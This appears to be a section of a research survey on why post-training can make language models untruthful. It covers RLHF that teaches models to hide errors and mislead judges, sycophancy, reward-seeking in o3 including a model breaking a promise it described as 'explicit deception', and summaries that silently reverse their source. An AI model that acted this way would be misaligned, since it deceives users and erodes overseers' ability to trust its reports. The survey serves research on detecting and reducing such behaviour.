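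The 30% to 40% figure may overstate the preference for agreement itself. A model told to support the user probably also writes more encouraging answers, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and the link to raters assumes unlimited comparisons. Real training achieves neither, so the formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

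### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even a judge with no bias towards agreement can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see important facts. For example, when ChatGPT searches the web, a user can give the answer a thumbs up without having seen the pages it is based on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what RLHF does in such cases.

One analysis assumes a rater who sees an incomplete record of what the model did, forms a belief about what probably happened, and estimates how good that was. The rater then compares records by these estimates, following the Bradley–Terry formula. G is the true value of what happened, and G_obs is the value the rater expects after reading the record. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns G_obs and trains the model to maximise it.

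The rater overestimates an outcome when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Averaged over everything a model does,

average G_obs − average G = average overestimate − average underestimate

Suppose the model that looks best to the rater is not really the best, and the model that is really best does not look best. The model that looks best then has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the other, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the rater overestimates this model more, underestimates it less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for records that depend on events without random noise. They call the greater overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call the reduced underestimation "overjustification", because the model gives up real value to make its good work visible.

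In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that discards error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose, with invented values, that installing the package succeeds half the time, and that success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the package 0. If the log doesn't mention the package, the rater believes there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and so values such a log at 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

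| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries openly | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −1.0 |

Training on this rater's choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them would no longer be the better strategy if the rater thought there was more than an 80% chance of a hidden failure when the log showed no error. When Lang and colleagues trained a small simulated agent on a simulated rater's choices, it switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the point they had calculated.

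Too much suspicion also causes problems. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the rater dislikes long logs. If the rater assumes that no message means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant looks best when it prints a long log anyway. Similar suspicion might lead a chat assistant to write long justifications that the user doesn't need.

The same accounting applies to the two answers about African mountains. Suppose a true answer is worth 1 and a false one 0, and a contractor gives the hedged answer (Mount Kenya) a 50% chance of being right and the fluent one (Mount Stanley) an 80% chance. If a model switches from the first to the second, the apparent value of its answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the true value falls from 1 to 0. A mistaken estimate of which answer is right is enough to cause this, even if the contractor has no preference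 for confident answers as such.

Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean the systematic creation of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The term does not imply intent. A model can be deceptive in this sense without being dishonest in the sense used earlier, because its internal state need not represent the answer as false.

Including the rater's limited view in the training method only partly solves the problem. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant used the command that discards errors. However many comparisons there are, the rater's choices can determine only an average value for the two cases, so the learned reward could still favour the command. In four settings where the standard method had failed, Lang and colleagues tried a reward model that accounted for the rater's beliefs. It found the best behaviour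 in three, and they attribute one of those successes to luck. It needed an exact description of the rater's beliefs, which no developer has for real people.

The result depends on the rater's beliefs lagging behind changes in the model's behavior. Once an assistant hides every error, a silent log always means a failure, and a rater who knew this would value the log at −5 instead of −1. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the rater knows exactly how the model behaves and reasons perfectly, though they consider this unrealistic. They don't cover models that falsely report their own results, a problem that would matter more for a chat assistant than hidden error messages. Their theorem compares ideal models, so it doesn't show how often or how badly real training goes wrong.

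### Why a base model makes up rare facts

A base model makes factual errors before anyone has judged its answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that some of these errors follow from learning to predict text, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Three of the four researchers listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and build a test in which half the items are valid statements from real text and half are false ones picked at random. A language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 / (number of false statements). Kalai and colleagues show that

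error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in recognising) − V / F − δ

V is the number of valid statements and F is the number of false ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

The proof treats the two kinds of recognition mistake separately. If the model rates a false statement above the threshold, it writes that statement with probability at least 1/F. The statement makes up only 1/(2F) of the test, so this kind of error is at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test. If the model instead rates valid statements below the threshold, some of the real text lies in the low-probability region. A model with small δ writes about as much from that region as real text does. The valid statements there can't account for all of this writing, because there are too few of them and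 each has a probability of at most 1/F, so the rest must be false.

Kalai and colleagues call a model with small δ calibrated, though this is a much weaker requirement than calibration as defined in the first section, because it concerns a single threshold. Prediction training should produce a small δ. If the model gave too much total probability to responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should keep adjusting them until their total matches the total in the training data.

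A model can't recognize a person's birthday among the 365 possible dates unless the training data contained it, because no pattern links names to birthdays. Saying "I don't know" would avoid an error, but a calibrated model says this only about as often as the training text does. People who write about a birthday usually know it and state the date, so the model states one too. This resembles Schulman and Goldberg's point that imitating someone better informed teaches a model to guess.

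Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that originated with Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday statements in the training data concern someone whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of further birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays don't appear at all, and a base model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong. Even if the model memorises every birthday that appears once, the share of those birthdays still estimates how often it will be asked about a missing one.

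The exact bound is weaker than this rule of thumb. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates, the error rate is at least

s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

with 99% probability, where s is the share that appear once. For s = 20% and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that the facts are completely unrelated to each other and that users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. In reality, users may ask about obscure people more often or less often than that.

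Rare facts are only one cause of errors in recognising valid statements. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The related reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. DeepSeek-V3 handled the task badly even though no fact it needed was missing from its training data.

Researchers disagree about what such theorems imply for finished assistants. A 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues called hallucination an innate limitation of language models. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain, although accuracy will never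 reach 100%. But the program Kalai and colleagues describe would answer very little. They also cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. So a model can avoid hallucination, but usually only by leaving out some valid answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

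Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is right with probability p averages p points by answering and none by saying "I don't know". Any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented content.

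They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected scores for other cases:

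| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question matters because different uses need different confidence thresholds. When the penalty is hidden, the best-scoring model depends on its size, since high penalties favor models that abstain often and low ones favor models that guess. A model that is told the penalty can do well at every level by abstaining more as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues want existing popular tests to adopt this scoring, because an extra hallucination test would have little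 effect while many others reward guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later version, published in *Nature* in April 2026. It corrects the penalty to 3 and adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer comparing accuracy scores would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method beat plain answering for all four models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. At a penalty of 0, however, the researchers changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

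Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the penalty. They would have scored higher by always abstaining. Stating the rule therefore doesn't ensure that a model follows it well, because the model also needs a reasonable estimate of its own chance of being right.

The later paper also gives an example of a less reliable model scoring higher on accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every SimpleQA question and gets more than three quarters wrong, but its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. GPT-5-mini scores higher when the questions state a penalty for wrong answers.

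These results show that common scores favour guessing, but not that finished models guess because developers pay attention to those scores. Testing that would require training or selecting otherwise identical models by different scores. The argument is more direct when the score is the training reward, as in Tülu 3, where the automatic check gave "I don't know" no more reward than a wrong answer.

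Olmo 3's method of comparing each reward with the group's average could discourage abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, anything else earns 0, and the model gives eight answers to a question: one lucky correct guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so training favours the correct guess, which is 0.875 above average, and disfavours the others, which are each 0.125 below. Across all seven guesses, guessing gains slightly on average, while abstaining loses. If every guess were wrong, all eight rewards would be equal and training would favour neither guessing nor abstaining, so the pressure to guess comes from questions on which guesses sometimes succeed.

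Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their analysis. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and marking the whole biography wrong for one false claim ignores how many errors it contains. Their three categories of response also leave out hedging, asking for clarification and omitting a doubtful detail. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since guessing can still raise a model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

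### Telling the explanations apart

All three weaknesses could lead a model to say that Mount Stanley is Africa's second-highest mountain. A biased judge might know that this is false but prefer it because the user said so. A judge without an atlas might simply find it convincing. A test with a correct answer key would mark it wrong, but would give "I don't know" the same zero. The explanations make different predictions about where such errors occur and what would reduce them:

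| | Biased judges | Judges who see too little | Tests with no credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where training should add false answers | Where users state false beliefs | Where judges can't check the answer | Where the model is unsure but sometimes guesses right |
| What should reduce them | Hiding the user's belief from the judge | Showing the judge the full record and good sources | Charging for errors or giving credit for abstaining |
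| What should help little | More sources for the judge | Hiding the user's belief | A more accurate answer key |

The causes can occur together. Human judges can discourage abstention, as tests do. Hosking and colleagues' raters, for example, penalised refusals. Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement, and also found that false arguments convinced some crowd workers. None of the three explanations accounts for BLOOMz, which gave more wrong answers after instruction tuning alone.

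An experiment could separate the two problems with judges by varying what raters see. Only some raters would get reliable sources, and half of each group would see the user's stated belief. If the sources removed the preference for false answers, the raters had lacked information. If raters who had read the sources still preferred false answers, but only when they could see the user's belief, they were biased towards agreement. To test the third explanation, developers could replace the raters with a correct answer key and train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without. If the copy without the penalty gave more wrong answers, errors in judging could not be the cause, because both copies would have the same correct answer key.

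## Experiments that train models on preferences and check the truth

Training on approval can in theory produce false answers, and experiments test whether it does. Researchers usually train a model on a reward based on people's judgments, then measure approval and correctness separately. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the model only seems more accurate. Researchers have found this pattern with reading questions, programs and shopping advice, although in the reading experiments the model and its judge usually lacked the text they needed to find the right answer.

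### Training for approval on stories and programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. In APPS, a set of programming problems, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

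The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on example answers, and then ran PPO with one of three rewards:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, trained on 8,525 human ratings of answers and their arguments
- a general reward model for reading, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena
- an automatic check for programming, which rewarded a program for passing the two easiest unit tests.

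The programming check stood in for a hurried human reviewer. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The check's verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

People then judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. The 35 reading judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten programming judges, all students, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

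| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain its result. With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate rose much more than their approval rate. If correctness stayed the same, the judges must also have rejected more correct answers, so the training made answers harder to judge as well as more persuasive.

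Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds against 540), and 71% to 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors with the trained model's outputs. The model's wrong arguments were often self-contradictory before training, but afterwards they were consistent and supported by better-looking evidence. Asked about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became more tangled and more likely to pass the tests that judges wrote. One passed every such test but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

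As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than before. This suggests that the earlier increase came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### What the reading models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious problem with the reading experiments. They inspected the code and found that both reward models had scored answers without seeing the story. The code gave the language model only about the first 480 tokens of the story during reinforcement learning. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, it answered no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4%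 of the validation questions.

In most cases, the language model could only guess and argue well, and the reward model could not penalise a wrong guess. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the story. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose in this run. It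 had done so in the original experiment, which suggests that the decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

The reanalysis corrected only one of the three settings and changed several things at once. It also had no human judges, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. The researchers found that the programming experiment's code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

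Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check a long text. They also said that many developers have to shorten inputs, and that they had neither told the models to deceive people nor directly rewarded them for it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper didn't explain the decision to withhold the story. They add that judges in earlier work who could not read the story had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

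The reply justifies the reward model's limited view of the text better than the language model's. Real judges often don't check sources, but a developer who wants correct answers is unlikely to hide most of the text from the model it is training. The reading experiments therefore show that when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right, training produces guesses that convince even people who have the story in front of them for three minutes. This fits Lang and colleagues' analysis of judges who see too little. The experiments do not show that preference training makes a model less truthful when it has the information it needs, and the one corrected setting suggests the opposite.

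The programming result is more convincing because most problem descriptions were complete. But the reward in that experiment came from two fixed tests, so the result may be as much evidence about sloppy automatic checks as about human preferences.

### Rewarding a satisfied customer

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a model that did have the relevant facts. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. In a simulated shop, a user can see the prices of three products and asks an assistant for one with a particular feature. The assistant's data state that the cheapest product has the feature, state that it lacks it, or don't mention it. The researchers made all three versions of 1,200 scenarios and compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for user satisfaction:

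| Assistant's data about the feature | Claimed it was present | Said it was unknown | Said it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

When the data did not mention the feature, a claim that it was present was unsupported but could have been true. Even when the data stated that the feature was absent, the trained model falsely claimed it was present about two times in three. After training, more than 80% of all responses received the highest satisfaction rating.

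A model could make such claims because it had lost track of the facts or because it had stopped reporting them. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief p that a statement was true, using the probability it gave to an answer in a multiple-choice question. They then compared p with what it told the user:

index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means that claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated.

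Suppose a model's beliefs about four features are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims only the first two, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.15 and σ is 0.354, so r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims the first and third instead, r falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A model that consistently claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs, but its r would be negative.

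Training raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. But the index could have risen partly because the model became readier to say yes. If a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and it claims every feature it considers more likely than not, its index is 0.13. If it claims every feature that it gives more than a 10% chance, its index is 0.48, even though its beliefs still fully determine its claims. The trained model also still claimed present features more often than absent ones (97.8% against 67.9%), so it hadn't become wholly indifferent to the truth.

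The effects were much smaller outside the shop. Four kinds of misleading language, including vague qualifiers and literally true but misleading statements, became 27 to 58 percentage points more common in the shop and 8 to 10 points more common in 2,400 other scenarios covering 100 assistant roles. These figures are based on grading by a language model, and people who graded the same kinds of language often disagreed with one another.

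Ordinary RLHF only partly resembles this training. In the shop, the feedback measured satisfaction with the conversation before anyone knew what the product could do. *RLHS* (2025), the earlier study that supplied the shop and the trained models, reports that users fared better when evaluators saw simulated outcomes before giving feedback. InstructGPT's contractors compared answers to many kinds of request and were not customers hoping for good news. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is a closer match, because users often click it before acting on the advice. The experiment shows that rewarding satisfaction can make a model misreport facts it has, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to broader training.

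### Whether base models already agree with users

The shop model made some false claims before its preference training, and sycophancy may also begin before that stage. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, a user described their background and beliefs, then asked a model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large pre-trained models already agreed with the user, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Agreement increased with model size.

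A researcher writing as nostalgebraist disputed the finding in 2023 after running the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models. In *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean the user had no influence. A different ending to the prompt raised this to 56.7%. The only models that clearly agreed with users were later ones that had been instruction-tuned.

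Part of the explanation may be that the Anthropic model with "0 steps" of RLHF in the 2022 study was not a pure base model. Anthropic may already have trained it to behave as if its prompt contained 14 conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues also found sycophancy in large base models from Google's PaLM family, and instruction tuning increased it.

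Yao and colleagues argue that part of the dispute comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. Such a count combines how strongly a user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer. They separate the two in multiple-choice questions:

lead = log P(model's answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the user's claim − lead with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original lead. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 70% and the suggested answer 10%, a lead of 1.95. Another model gives them 45% and 30%, a lead of 0.41. A push of 1 changes only the second model's answer, although the claim influenced both models equally. Tuning can therefore make a model change its answers less often without reducing the weight it gives the user's claim.

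The researchers applied this measure to 13 model versions from five families. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave a professor's claim more weight than one from an unreliable source. But when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did, however certain it had been at first. When the objection named another answer, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones.

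Yang and colleagues found the opposite about giving way to objections. In their test, base models abandoned between 59.0% and 78.4% of correct answers, more than any later version in the same family. Both studies included Tülu 3, so differences between the tests probably explain much of the difference in results. Yang and colleagues let models answer freely and had GPT-5.5 write objections that escalated to arguments and citations. A base model predicts text, so it may well follow a detailed rebuttal with a concession, even if it ignores a bare "Are you sure?" Base models can therefore look more or less sycophantic than tuned ones, depending on what the user says.

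Preference training can also make a model agree with users more when nobody has rewarded agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers measured sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B Instruct after each stage of post-training. The rate more than doubled during DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. In some of the DPO pairs, GPT judged which answer was better, while in others the preferred answer was the one from the stronger of two models. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more sycophancy than the full set, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the effect.

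The researchers then trained 15 models on pairs from different combinations of teachers. The trained model's sycophancy closely followed

log(sycophancy rate of the preferred teacher / sycophancy rate of the rejected teacher)

So if the stronger teacher also agrees with users more often, the trained model can learn to do the same, even from pairs on neutral subjects. Yang and colleagues measured increases of only 2 to 4 points from DPO in an Olmo 3 model of the same size, so the effect also depends on the test. Still, the teacher experiment shows how preference training could spread sycophancy without human judges who prefer flattery.

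### Siding with the grader

Automatic checks remove the human judge, but a model can still learn to aim for whatever the check rewards instead of what its developers wanted. Its behaviour looks the same either way while the two coincide. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader preferred one behaviour and the developer's leadership the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of siding with the grader is

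log-odds(rate when the grader wants the behaviour) − log-odds(rate when the other party wants it)

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training. They first used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the measure changed comparatively little, so the later models were not just following all the documents more closely. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

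In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it:

| | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted the task completed | Broke the promise, believing the grader wanted honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late stage | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late model's reasoning included a reminder that leadership wanted honesty, a prediction that the grader would run unit tests, and the label "explicit deception" for its own plan, which the model then carried out. This fits the definition of dishonesty better than most false answers do, because the model's reasoning contained the truth. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a much larger difference at the late stage.

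The percentages depend on the implanted beliefs, so they are poor estimates of how often o3 would break a promise in normal use. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The method also made mistakes when Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please the user leaning slightly towards the grader. They add that their results apply to the coding environments they tested, so the same model might not slant its answers to factual questions. If a model's honesty depends on what it predicts a grader will reward, though, a good score on an honesty test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

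### Summaries that reverse their source

Post-training can also make a model misreport a text because it disagrees with it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents that presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accepted and the other made a conflicting claim. The models had to summarise each document. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was

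gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims − faithful summaries of rejected claims

in percentage points. All 22 models and intermediate versions had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. It grew most during DPO:

| | Gap after instruction tuning | Gap after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 points | 26.1 points |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 points | 31.2 points |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 points | 11.3 points |

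The kind of failure also changed after DPO. On safety-related subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, Tülu 3 70B summarised 90.9% of rejected claims faithfully after instruction tuning, but 36.3% after DPO. The share of summaries that reversed the claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A reversed summary may be true, but it is still a hallucination because the source does not support it. A model that has learned to reject misconceptions could therefore do well on TruthfulQA while misinforming someone who wants to know what a document claims.

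To test the cause, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models on the Tülu 3 data with and without the safety examples. Removing these examples improved faithfulness on safety-related documents by 2.2 points after instruction tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. The overall gap after DPO shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because faithfulness fell slightly on factual and mathematical claims. Rebuilding the preference pairs so that faithful summaries were preferred cut the gap much more, from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

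The researchers suggest that the original pairs penalise faithful summaries of harmful claims. Their own check gives this limited support. The Tülu 3 reward model preferred the faithful summary less often in safety-related pairs (78.6%) than in pairs on subjective questions (97.4%), but it still did so in most of them. The researchers also note that they did not compare DPO with other algorithms on identical data, so the fault may lie in the preference data rather than in DPO.

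Silent reversals may come mostly from the invented documents, which state false claims with great authority. When seven models summarised 328 real posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful under the ordinary prompt. Most of the unfaithful summaries weakened the claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Across all prompts, only 2 of 4,592 responses reversed a post's claim without notice.

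### Where tuning protects against sycophancy

Post-training can also make a model less likely to abandon correct answers under pressure but more likely to agree with users' opinions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, SmolLM3 followed the same pattern as Tülu 3. The base model abandoned 65.9% of correct answers, and the final version abandoned 42.6%. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 71.4% to 91.7%.

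Tuning may also protect a model from later training that would make it more sycophantic. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately produced sycophantic models by training them to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems. The users' answers in the training examples were all correct, but the trained models also confirmed wrong answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had warned of this risk in preference data where most users are correct.

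Africa and Mani then applied consistency training, in which a model learns from its own outputs to answer more uniformly. This raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. They credit RLHF with preventing the increase, but the tuned versions had also learned from example answers, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The models' sycophancy was also artificial, and they ran the larger models only once. The result is therefore better evidence that earlier tuning changes the effect of later training than that RLHF makes ordinary assistants less sycophantic.

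## Confidence and internal signs of belief before and after tuning

A false answer does less harm when the user, or a program handling the answer, can tell that it is doubtful. Several studies compare models' confidence with their accuracy before and after tuning, and others look for the truth in a network's internal state when its output is false. Tuning usually makes a model's computed probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right, but much of the information they lose seems to remain inside the network. Ordinary users never see these probabilities.

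### Reading and scoring confidence

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D. A free-form answer has several tokens, so they have to combine the probabilities. If a model gives "Mount" 90% and then "Kenya" 60%, the product is 54% and the average is 75%. Products shrink as answers get longer, so many studies use an average.

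Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by following its answer with a question such as "Is this answer correct?" and reading the probability of "Yes". Or they can have the model state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase, from "very low" to "very high". The wording of an ordinary answer, such as "I think" or a refusal, is another sign of how confident the model is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model's probabilities can be well calibrated when its statements of confidence are not, or the reverse.

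The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Figures from Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, provide a worked example. They had the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer TriviaQA questions, then asked it whether each answer was correct. Confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Sorted into ten equal groups, the answers looked like this:

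| Group | Average confidence | Answers that were right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 16.5% | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 20.9% | 20.8 |
| 3 | 23.4% | 23.9% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 34.3% | 63.4 |
| 5 | 100.0% | 45.4% | 54.6 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| 7 | 100.0% | 73.8% | 26.2 |
| 8 | 100.0% | 82.2% | 17.8 |
| 9 | 100.0% | 91.2% | 8.8 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 5.7 |

The gaps add up to 254.8 points. Each group holds a tenth of the answers, so the ECE is 25.5 points, or 0.255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The model was almost certain of its answers in seven groups whose accuracy ranged from 34% to 94%, and it was underconfident in the two lowest groups.

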